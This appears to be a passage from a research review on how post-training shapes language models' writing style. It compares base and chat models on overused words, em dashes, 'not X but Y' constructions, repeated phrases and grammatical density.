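The second part of the explanation is that structure reinforces itself. Once a text has a heading or a numbered item, more are likely to follow. This is plausible, though Mahapatra acknowledges that no experiment has tested it directly. It is also compatible with a post-training effect. Suppose every answer with one heading ends up with five. If post-training raises the probability of the first heading from 2% to 40%, the average number per answer rises from 0.1 to 2. Most of the headings then come from self-reinforcement, but the increase happens because post-training made the first one more likely.

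### Rewarding spread during pretraining

Since Mahapatra thinks that fine-tuning can't fix the style, the paper tries a remedy in pretraining. Entropy regularisation rewards a model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens. The training objective, which the model minimises, is

loss = prediction error − λ × entropy

where λ sets the size of the reward. Mahapatra trained four models with 410 million parameters from scratch on part of the Pile.

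| λ | Average ratio to corpus | Perplexity | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
| 1.0 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5.0 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

Mahapatra considers λ = 5.0 the best setting. It reduced the distance between the average ratio and the ideal of 1 from 0.37 to 0.22, and produced the most varied four-word sequences.

However, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose sixteenfold, from 48 to 786. A perplexity of 48 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 48. Mahapatra interprets the increase as a sign of greater diversity rather than lower quality. But the perplexity was measured on held-out text from the Pile, so the model with the strongest regularisation had become much worse at predicting the corpus whose style it was supposed to match. Its high diversity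 score is weak evidence of good writing, since random words would also score well.

The weakest regularisation, λ = 0.1, brought the average ratio closest to 1 and barely raised perplexity, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that only strong regularisation works. An average near 1 is also a poor target, because overused and unused features can cancel out. At λ = 5.0, the model's text contained "robust" 4.6 times as often as the corpus and numbered lists 3.2 times as often, while ten of the 24 features never appeared.

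Mahapatra also reports that this small model was closer to its corpus than three commercial models, whose averages were between 6.8 and 12.3 away from 1. The model without any regularisation was also closer than all three, at 0.37, so the advantage doesn't come from the regularisation. None of the four small models had any post-training, so the experiment can't show whether post-training causes the style.

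### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, developed a way to count how many of a chat model's token choices post-training changed, which measures of whole texts can't show. The chat model first answers a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, the base model then ranks the possible next tokens, given the question and the answer so far. The researchers call a position unshifted if the chat model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

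Across 1,000 examples with Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens ranked first in the base model, and 92.2% ranked in its top three. In three pairs of models of about this size, the paper puts the share of shifted positions at 5% to 7%. The tokens at these positions were mostly greetings, connectives and openings such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", and refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words were usually unshifted. For example, in an answer about the smallest breed of dog, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first given the preceding words. Differences between the two models shrank as an answer went on.

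Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed earlier in 2023 in the LIMA paper. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. Zhou and colleagues' evidence was that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced a capable assistant. Lin and colleagues did no fine-tuning and instead gave base models a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style. In their evaluation, strong base models with this prompt matched or outperformed the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

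These percentages compare the models' predictions of the next token at each position in text the chat model has already written. That text sets the style, so even a base model is likely to go on like an assistant after "Thank you for asking! The". The method therefore understates how far apart the models' answers would be if each wrote its own, and the 78% figure doesn't mean that a base model left to itself would write 78% of the same answer.

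A word's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes, so comparing ranks can miss a loss of variety. Suppose a base model begins an answer with its most likely word 40% of the time, and the chat model begins with the same word 98% of the time. The position counts as unshifted, but 60 of every 100 base-model answers would begin with a different word, compared with two of the chat model's.

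The word "superficial" is also debatable when the changed tokens include refusals, because changing one early token from "Here" to "sorry" can determine whether the user gets an answer.

Two 2026 papers extend the comparison to reasoning tasks. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied the ranking method to models trained on mathematics and logic problems, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

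| Comparison | Ranked first | Second or third | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: Llama 2 7B, base to chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues: after SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues: after reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted tokens included many words typical of the training problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "sequence". After reinforcement learning, few tokens shifted, and those that did were more often words for calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "total".

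The first two rows are probably similar by coincidence. Lin and colleagues started from a base model, while Zhang and colleagues apparently started from models that had already been through post-training, so Zhang and colleagues' figures measure a further change. SFT was also more intensive than reinforcement learning. It ran for about 1,500 steps rather than 190, at five times the learning rate, and the reinforcement learning included a small KL penalty.

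A second study, *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), does start from a base model. It measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5 32B and versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. In answers to competition mathematics problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a cautious training recipe and at more than 83% for one without a KL penalty. A version trained with SFT differed from the base model at many more positions, throughout its answers. Because this method compares probabilities and not just ranks, it would also have detected a token that stayed ranked first but became much more probable.

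Even where the reinforcement-learning models diverged clearly from the base model, more than 80% of their top choices were among the base model's top three. This training mostly promoted options that the base model already ranked highly.

### How a few tokens change a whole text

A changed token affects everything after it. If a chat model begins with "Here are" where its base model would have started an ordinary sentence, a list will probably follow. The base model would also continue that list once it had started, so most of its tokens count as unshifted. The count therefore includes only one or two changed tokens, even though the reader gets a different kind of answer.

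Meng and colleagues tested this kind of steering by having the base model write most of each answer, while the version trained by reinforcement learning chose the token only where the two models diverged strongly. With the cautious recipe, replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9% of the text, raised the base model's accuracy on one set of competition problems from 8% to 25%, the level of the trained model. When the roles were reversed, about 29 base-model tokens were enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to 8%.

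For the less cautious recipe, raising accuracy from 8% to 44% took about 280 tokens, or 7.8% of the text. Most of the base-model tokens inserted into the trained models' answers looked reasonable, and a person might have considered them interchangeable with the originals. The experiment shows that the model writing most of the tokens need not determine whether an answer is correct. Because it measured accuracy, it doesn't show how many tokens it takes to change a style.

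Small differences also add up for a detector. If 5% of the tokens in a 400-token answer come from changed choices, the detector has 20 places to check. As an invented example, suppose that at each place a chat model picks the typical assistant wording 60% of the time and a human writer picks it 20% of the time. The wording at one place is weak evidence of who wrote the text, because people use the assistant's wording too. But a detector that flagged any text with at least eight such wordings would catch 98% of the chat model's texts and wrongly flag 3% of the human ones.

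A 100-token answer would have only five such places. Flagging texts with at least three assistant-like wordings would catch 68% of the chat model's texts and wrongly flag 6% of the human ones. Real clues are not independent and differ in strength, but longer texts are still easier to tell apart, which is why commercial detectors recommend a minimum amount of text. For the same reason, Anand and colleagues chose sources long enough for continuations of at least 250 words.

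## Which words and phrases become more common, and by how much?

Post-training makes some words many times more common. When continuing medical abstracts, for example, one Llama chat model wrote "underscore" about 29 times as often as its base model. Other words become rarer, and em dashes disappeared altogether in a small test of another Llama model. It is less clear whether post-training causes several well-known features of chatbot prose, because researchers have compared chat models only with human writers, and the base models may already have had these features. This limitation applies to the first lists of "ChatGPT words", most counts of em dashes and the evidence on stock phrases.

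### Twenty-one words in scientific abstracts

Readers noticed in 2023 and 2024 that the verb "delve" was spreading through scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched for similar words. They found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. After excluding words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", they took the 50 with the largest percentage increases. They then had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries, and kept only those of the 50 words that GPT-3.5 used significantly more often than the human authors had.

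This left 21 words. The list counts each form of a word separately, so "delve" accounts for four entries and "underscore" for three. The table shows how often four of the 21 occur per million words.

| Word | PubMed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
| groundbreaking | 1.0 | 39 | 18 |
| underscore | 7.9 | 18 | 1,365 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini overuse different words. "Delves" appears about one-eighth as often in GPT-4o mini's abstracts as in GPT-3.5's, while "underscore" appears 75 times as often. A list of typical AI words can therefore become outdated when a new model is released.

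Juzek and Ward had no base versions of these models, so they had to look for the cause indirectly. To check whether GPT-3.5 was simply reproducing its training data, they counted the words in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia. "Delves" occurred at most 3.2 times per million words in any of them. The paper describes GPT-3.5's rates as far higher than those in all the corpora. This is true of most of the words, but "surpasses", "surpassing", "realm" and "boasts" were each more common in one of the corpora than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. The corpora are also only stand-ins for GPT-3.5's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

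Another theory is that the words come from the English of the contractors who rate answers, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of English from different countries. However, the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, so a word used once per million words would appear about once.

They also found no evidence that the network's architecture was responsible. Llama 2's base and chat models share an architecture, so Juzek and Ward measured how well each model predicted the human abstracts and GPT-3.5's versions. Lower scores mean better prediction. The base model scored 1.62 on the human text and 1.63 on GPT-3.5's, while the chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89. Only the chat model predicted GPT-3.5's text clearly better than the human text, which suggests something in post-training makes such text more probable. The scores cover whole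 abstracts, though, so the 21 words may have contributed little to the difference. The chat models' advantage on GPT-3.5's text was smaller in Llama 3 and 3.1.

### One model before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a base model, Llama 3.2 3B, with its chat version. They took 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, dropped those with fewer than 40 words and split each of the remaining 9,853 in half. Both models continued each first half. After GPT-4o removed loops and commentary, the base model's continuations came to 2.3 million words and the chat model's to 2.2 million. A program labelled every word with its part of speech and dictionary form, so "underscores" and "underscored" count as the same verb. For each word, a chi-square test checked whether the two models' rates differed by more than chance would usually produce.

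| Word | Base, per million | Chat, per million | Ratio | Base model's uses | 95% range of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 | 1 | 15 to over 3,000 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33 | 2 | 9 to 270 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 32 | 4 | 13 to 120 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 | 7 | 14 to 73 |

The last two columns are estimates from the published rates, and the ranges account only for chance variation in the base model's count. "Nuanced" has the largest ratio, but "underscore" is better evidence of a large increase because the base model used it several times. The chat model still wrote "underscore" only once every 8,000 words, compared with about once every 730 words for GPT-4o mini in the earlier study.

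"Nuanced" is probably more common than the table suggests. The second word on Juzek and Ward's list is the verb "nuance", at 39 per million. In most of these cases, the program presumably mistook the adjective "nuanced" for a form of this verb.

The chat model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its text than in the original human endings of the abstracts. This suggests that post-training did not mainly correct a shortage of ordinary words in the base model's text, since that would have brought many of these words close to the human rate.

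Some of the 814 words, like "radar", reflect the topic of an abstract rather than a preference for certain wording. Other examples at the top of the list are "staffing" and "theanine", a compound found in tea. The chi-square test makes this problem worse because it treats every occurrence as independent. If the chat model mentions theanine 19 times in one continuation, the test counts 19 pieces of evidence, even though the model took up the topic only once.

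The comparison also doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization caused the overuse, because Llama's chat model went through both. Juzek and Ward attribute it mainly to preference tuning, partly because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes it, and partly because raters in a separate experiment slightly preferred abstracts with more of these words. But the word counts would look the same if the chat model had picked up "underscore" from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

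### Six model families

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi, using 42,000 abstracts from 2012 to 2021. They recorded only whether a word appeared in a 50-token passage from each continuation, so repeating "theanine" 19 times in one text counts the same as mentioning it once.

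For each word, the table shows the percentage of model passages that contain it minus the percentage of human passages that do, in percentage points, averaged over the six families. If a word was not in the published top 20, the table gives the highest value it could have had.

| Word | Base models minus humans | Chat models minus humans |
|---|---|---|
| these | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| furthermore | 2.1 or less | 7.7 |
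| additionally | 2.1 or less | 7.4 |
| highlight (verb) | 2.1 or less | 5.9 |
| crucial | 2.1 or less | 5.3 |
| suggest | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| also | 9.4 | 4.4 or less |
| result (noun) | 13.2 | 4.4 or less |

Isolating the effect of post-training requires comparing chat models with base models as well as with people. Both kinds of model use "suggest" much more often than people do, and post-training barely changes the average overuse. "Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" became common only after post-training, while the use of "also" and "result" moved back towards human levels.

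These words are more common than "delves" because the measure favours frequent words. A word that goes from 0.01% of passages to 1% appears in a hundred times as many, but its score rises by only about one point. The list therefore complements one ranked by ratio.

Juzek and colleagues also calculate how much of the overuse to attribute to post-training. With I, B and H as the shares of chat-model, base-model and human passages that contain a word, the score is

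min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose a word's share is 20% in the chat model, 12% in the base model and 10% in human text. The chat model's share is 8 points above the base model's and 10 above the human share. The score takes the smaller difference, 8, and subtracts the base model's 2-point excess over humans, which gives 6. But post-training raised the word's share by 8 points. The formula subtracts the base model's excess twice, so it understates the change for any word that the base model already overused. Even so, "furthermore" scores 7.5 points and "crucial" 5.2. The paper calls the score a "preference shift", but like the 2025 study it compares only base models and finished chat models, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

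Overall, the chat models' vocabulary was closer to human usage than the base models' in five of the six families. The exception was Llama, the family in the 2025 study, and it was the exception again in a further sample of abstracts. The list of 813 overused words is compatible with this overall shift towards human usage, because it contained only words that had become more common and so left out improvements such as the fall in "result". But when Juzek and colleagues looked only at nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the chat models were further from human usage than the base models in four families.

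The models always chose the most probable next token in this study, so the differences may be smaller at the settings people normally use.

### Em dashes

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI writing, in essays on ten everyday topics. It is one of the few comparisons that include a base model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per thousand, and the chat version wrote none in 9,241 words.

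The base model wrote four em dashes and the chat model wrote none, which is very little evidence of a decline. If both models used them equally often, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. Two Llama chat models also wrote no em dashes in about 40,000 further words, which strengthens the case for a real decline. Headings, lists and bold text fell from 28 instances in the base model's essays to five in the chat model's.

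Freeburg also counted em dashes in other developers' chat models, first with an ordinary essay prompt and then with an added instruction to avoid Markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type. The figures are em dashes per thousand words.

| Chat model | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
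| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Post-training evidently removed em dashes from Llama but not from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1's base model used them about as often as Llama's, post-training must have made them about 20 times more common, and the direction of the change would depend on the developer. But Freeburg had no base model from any family that uses many em dashes, so GPT-4.1's base model may have used them often from the start. For every family except Llama, the figures compare chat models only with people.

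The human rate is also uncertain. Eight published essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per thousand words, but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. The Pew Research Center's count for web pages from early 2023 works out to 0.58 per thousand, close to the Llama base model's rate. GPT-4.1 used em dashes about three times as often as the essayists and 18 times as often as the web pages. Some people use them more than any of these models.

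Freeburg proposes that models learn from Markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and that they keep using em dashes when told to avoid formatting because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation. The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this explanation, but those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which nearly or entirely stopped using em dashes, fit it less well. Freeburg attributes such differences to fine-tuning and acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to test, since it can explain both high and low rates.

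### "Not X but Y"

In another familiar pattern, the writer rejects one description to offer a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In classical rhetoric, correcting oneself for effect is called epanorthosis. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) measured how often "not X but Y" and similar forms appear per 10,000 words in texts by three Claude models and by human writers.

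| Genre | Human | Claude | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| News | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

On these figures, the models overuse the construction in speeches and underuse it in informal answers. A single average across genres would hide both differences. But neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for seven tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.007. The human speeches also include some by Jefferson and Lincoln, so the difference in speeches may partly reflect how oratory has changed over two centuries.

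Errors in the counting program could change the results even more. When Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of the cases it flagged in model text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text. People often use "not" and "but" close together without correcting anything. The English program's accuracy is unknown, but as an illustration, if it made the same errors, the corrected rates for speeches would be about 2.5 for people and 27 for the models, a ratio of about 11 instead of 2.2. For informal answers, the rates would be about 1.4 and 1.1, and most of the apparent underuse would disappear. The evidence for overuse in speeches seems stronger than the evidence for underuse elsewhere.

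Boggia had no base model to compare against and attributes the overuse to preference tuning partly by analogy with Juzek and Ward's work on single words. *Not X, but When* compares base and fine-tuned models more directly, for the Mandarin version of the construction. In all five open families it covers, the fine-tuned model used the construction more often than the base model. Post-training therefore probably encourages it, although most of the open base models used it so rarely that their fine-tuned versions remained below the human rate.

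The Mandarin study also counted corrections as optional if nothing in the context had suggested the rejected idea, or if the text had already made the correction. Of 307 uses by commercial models, 52.8% were optional, compared with a third of 33 human uses. Only four of the models' uses were wrong, for example because they rejected something true. Combined with the overall rates, these shares imply that the commercial models made roughly 4 to 15 times as many optional corrections per character as people did, and 2 to 7 times as many needed ones. The human sample is small, so these multiples are rough.

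"Rather than" has a similar function in English. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that it appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in language-technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" became less common over the same period, but their decline accounts for at most a tenth of the rise, so authors were rejecting alternatives more often and not just switching phrases.

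Zamaraeva and colleagues gave several chat models the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest. For 200 papers from 2019, "rather than" appeared 0.11 times per thousand words in the originals, 0.08 times in GPT-4o's versions and 1.98 times in GPT-6-sol's. Use of the phrase therefore varies widely even among one developer's chat models. The comparison includes no base models, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase came from post-training.

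### Repeated phrases

A model can also overuse phrases made up of ordinary words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared about eight million words from various language models with the same amount of human text. In the model text, 31.2% of four-word sequences repeated an earlier one, compared with 11.3% in the human text. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text.

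The same difference appears between two memoirs. In *The Inner Life of an AI*, which ChatGPT wrote under a human editor's direction in 2022, distinct four-word sequences made up 75.6% of all four-word sequences. In an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, they made up 98.9%. ChatGPT's book contains "as an AI" 110 times in about 31,000 words. However, many ordinary writers would presumably repeat themselves more than Adams did.

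In the larger comparison, the model texts may share phrases because they share subjects. They came from a set of prompts put to several models, and many of them may have answered the same or similar prompts. A person answering the same questions repeatedly would also reuse some wording. Matching the human and model texts by prompt would remove this problem.

Massaro compares models only with people, so the results can't show that post-training causes the repetition. Karouzos and colleagues compared OLMo 3 models and found evidence against this, since the variety of word sequences across answers to the same prompt held steady or rose after post-training. But Massaro counted repetition across a whole collection, and a chat model could vary its wording among answers to each prompt while still using "one of the most" in answers to thousands of different prompts.

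## How do grammar and sentence structure change?

Post-training makes a model's sentences denser. Chat models turn more verbs into nouns and attach more participial clauses than people do, while the base versions of Llama 3 stay fairly close to human rates. Newer chat models do the same in most kinds of writing. One study of news text, which tested only base models, found that people used more participial clauses than the models did.

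### Biber's features

The 67 features behind Biber's dimensions range from contractions and first-person pronouns to types of subordinate clause. Three of them matter most here. A present participial clause adds an action with an "-ing" verb that has no subject of its own. GPT-4o produced two in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "rejection" and "disappointment" in "The committee's rejection of the plan caused disappointment." Without nominalizations, that sentence could be "The committee rejected the plan, and people felt let down." An agentless passive, such as "the window was broken", leaves out who did it.

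*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) links pronouns, contractions and words like "anyway" to interactive writing. Nominalizations, participles and adjectives placed before nouns tend to make writing denser. People use all of these features, at rates that depend on the situation.

### The same texts continued by base and chat models

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, counted 66 of Biber's features in parallel human and model texts. They collected 12,000 human texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the output with the second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3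 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers removed every text for which any model refused or gave an unusable response, which left 8,290. They also built a second corpus of 9,615 texts to check the results.

The chat models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations about 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o was usually furthest from human rates.

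| Feature | GPT-4o's rate divided by human rate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clauses as subjects | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalizations | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by "and" or "or" | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Agentless passives | about 0.5 | – |

The effect size is the average difference relative to how much texts vary. Nominalizations have a smaller ratio than "that" clauses but a larger effect size, so they are the more consistent sign of GPT-4o's style.

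Llama 3's base models were closer to human rates than the post-trained ones, so post-training must have caused most of the difference. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models an informationally dense, noun-heavy style and limits their ability to write in other styles. Model size mattered much less, since the 70-billion-parameter models deviated from human writing in much the same ways as the smaller ones.

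The researchers also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify a text's source from its grammar alone. It picked the correct source from the six models and human writers 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors came from confusing two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of model texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as model-written.

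Base-model text can still be distinguished from human text. Random forests typically reached 93% to 98% accuracy when separating human text from that of one particular model. A simpler classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature did about as well on the chat models but reached only about 75% on the Llama base models. These base models use each feature at a nearly human rate, but they seem to combine features in ways that people don't.

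GPT-4o's prose is dense, but it uses fewer passives than academic prose. Milička and colleagues found a similar mixture when they scored 16 models on Biber's broader dimensions. Most models shifted towards informational prose and explicit reference, but away from the "abstract" style that passives help to define. GPT-4o's vocabulary also differs from that of academic prose. Reinhart and colleagues found "tapestry" in 23% of its texts and "amidst" in 27%, across genres where people rarely use them.

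Chat models cut pronouns and add adjectives even when they edit a finished human draft. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. When researchers asked models for minimal edits to existing essays, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. The comparison includes no base models, so it can't isolate the effect of post-training.

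### Newer models in five registers

A 500-word opening gives a model a good deal of style to copy. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) studied what models write without one. Their prompts described only the situation, for example with a one-sentence summary of a news story or the ages and relationship of two speakers. They tested seven chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Apertus families on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. For each register, they compared 600 texts per model with human texts from before ChatGPT, using maximum mean discrepancy on Biber's features.

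Two samples of human text were at most about 0.0025 apart on this measure. Every model was much further from human writing in every register. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually brought a model only a little closer, and never within the human range.

Every model used participial clauses and nominalizations more often than humans did in every register, except for the two Qwen models in short stories. The main findings of Reinhart and colleagues therefore hold for newer chat models, including in news.

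The description "noun-heavy" applies less widely. The models used nouns other than nominalizations more often than humans did in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but less often in academic writing. The models' conversations were also less involved than human ones, while most models' academic introductions were more narrative. These results suggest that chat models reduce the differences between registers and also make prose denser.

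The Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus came closest in academic and how-to writing. Nieth and colleagues left out base models because these tend not to follow instructions, so the study can't show how much of the difference between human and model text comes from post-training.

### Sentences that are harder to read

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. They counted constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or more difficult reading, such as strings of three or more nouns, relative clauses without "that" ("the job you hate"), and lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("this asymmetry bites").

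All nine models used both inanimate subjects of this kind and rare word sequences more often than the human texts did. In conversation, most models also used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". Part of the difference may come from the choice of human text, since the researchers compared the models' chats with film subtitles, and their essays with essays by school students.

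To avoid that problem, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which kept most of the meaning but changed the wording. If a construction became rarer after translation, the model had probably chosen it over a plainer alternative. Machine translation favours common wording and so might reduce these features in any text, but text from the Llama models and the OLMo 3 base model changed little. Text from OLMo 3's reasoning model changed as much as text from the leading models. Among the OLMo 3 models, the effect was smallest for the base model, larger for the ordinary chat model and largest for the reasoning model.

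The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards brevity over clarity. They tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen2.5 chat model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. Each sentence had two correct versions, and one was usually shorter, for example by leaving out an optional "that". Without a KL penalty, every run with a length penalty ended up producing the short version almost every time. The model also dropped "that" in related constructions it hadn't seen in training, but the preference for short versions spread to only one of four unrelated constructions.

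This shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but not that it explains the style of commercial models. Developers can apparently reverse the trend, whatever its cause, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

### Why one study of news found the opposite

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) found that journalists used more participial clauses than models. The human texts were opening paragraphs from the *New York Times*. The model texts came from *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023), which asked six models to continue each article from its headline and first words.

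Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed each sentence with the English Resource Grammar instead of counting Biber's features. Its hand-built rules cover about 94% of well-edited English and identify every construction in a sentence. In samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists' text contained 1,736 participial clauses, while the models' text contained an average of 1,116.

Sentence length explains part of this gap. The journalists' sentences averaged about 22.3 tokens and the models' 18.7, so human sentences had more room for an extra clause. Per 1,000 tokens, the rates are about 3.1 for the journalists and 2.4 for the models, which reduces the human excess from 56% to about 30%.

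*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used the same grammar, helps to explain the rest. It repeated the comparison using *New York Times* paragraphs from 2025 and six newer chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It also points out that the models in the earlier study were all base models. The table compares the results on participial clauses.

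| Study | Human text | Models | Models' use compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues | Six genres | Llama 3, base | Close to human |
| Reinhart and colleagues | Six genres | Llama 3 and GPT-4o, chat | 2 to 5 times |
| Nieth and colleagues | BBC news | Seven chat models | Higher |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | *New York Times*, 2023–24 | Six base models | 0.64 times per sentence |
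| Gude and colleagues | *New York Times*, 2025 | Six chat models | Higher |

The type of model best explains the contrary result, as all the chat models overused these clauses and none of the base models clearly did. Genre can't explain it, because chat models used the clauses more often than humans did in both sets of news articles. Definitions may affect the size of the gap, since Biber's category and the grammar's don't cover exactly the same clauses, but they can't easily explain why the direction changed between two studies that used the same grammar.

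The two news studies don't prove this on their own, because the chat models were also newer and received different prompts. Gude and colleagues also found one participial construction to be typical of the older models, which makes the change between generations less clear-cut. The Llama 3 comparison is better evidence for an effect of post-training, because its base and chat models are from the same generation.

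### Less variety in news grammar

Both news studies also measured grammatical variety with the Shannon index, which is higher when a text uses many constructions about equally often. In the 2025 study, the journalists scored 3.34 and the base models scored between 3.22 and 3.28. The difference is fairly small, equivalent to about 28 equally common constructions for the journalists and 25 to 27 for the models.

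The results differed for lexical types, which are groups of words with the same grammatical behaviour, such as verbs that take a particular kind of object. Five of the six base models used a more varied mix of lexical types than the journalists did.

Gude and colleagues found that the newer chat models were less varied than the older base models in both respects, especially in lexical types. The journalists' writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so changes in the news don't explain the decline. The newer models' sentences were also more uniform.

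| Text | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023–24 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Six base models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Six chat models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

The chat models wrote longer sentences than the journalists, but with a more regular structure, and the grammar program analysed them more easily. It handled about 98% of the chat models' sentences, compared with 93% to 95% of the journalists'. It took about 8 seconds to analyse a GPT-4o sentence of 31 to 35 tokens and about 13 seconds for a journalist's sentence of the same length.

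Model generation and post-training change together in this design, so it can't separate their effects. The closest thing to a matched pair is Mistral 7B, which appears as a base model in the older group and as a later chat version in the newer one. Its average sentence grew from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens, and its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%. Model size can't explain that change, but the prompt might. The base models continued a headline and three words, while the chat models had to write as professional journalists and produce a paragraph of several sentences, for example two or three. Having to fit a story into so few sentences probably makes each one longer.

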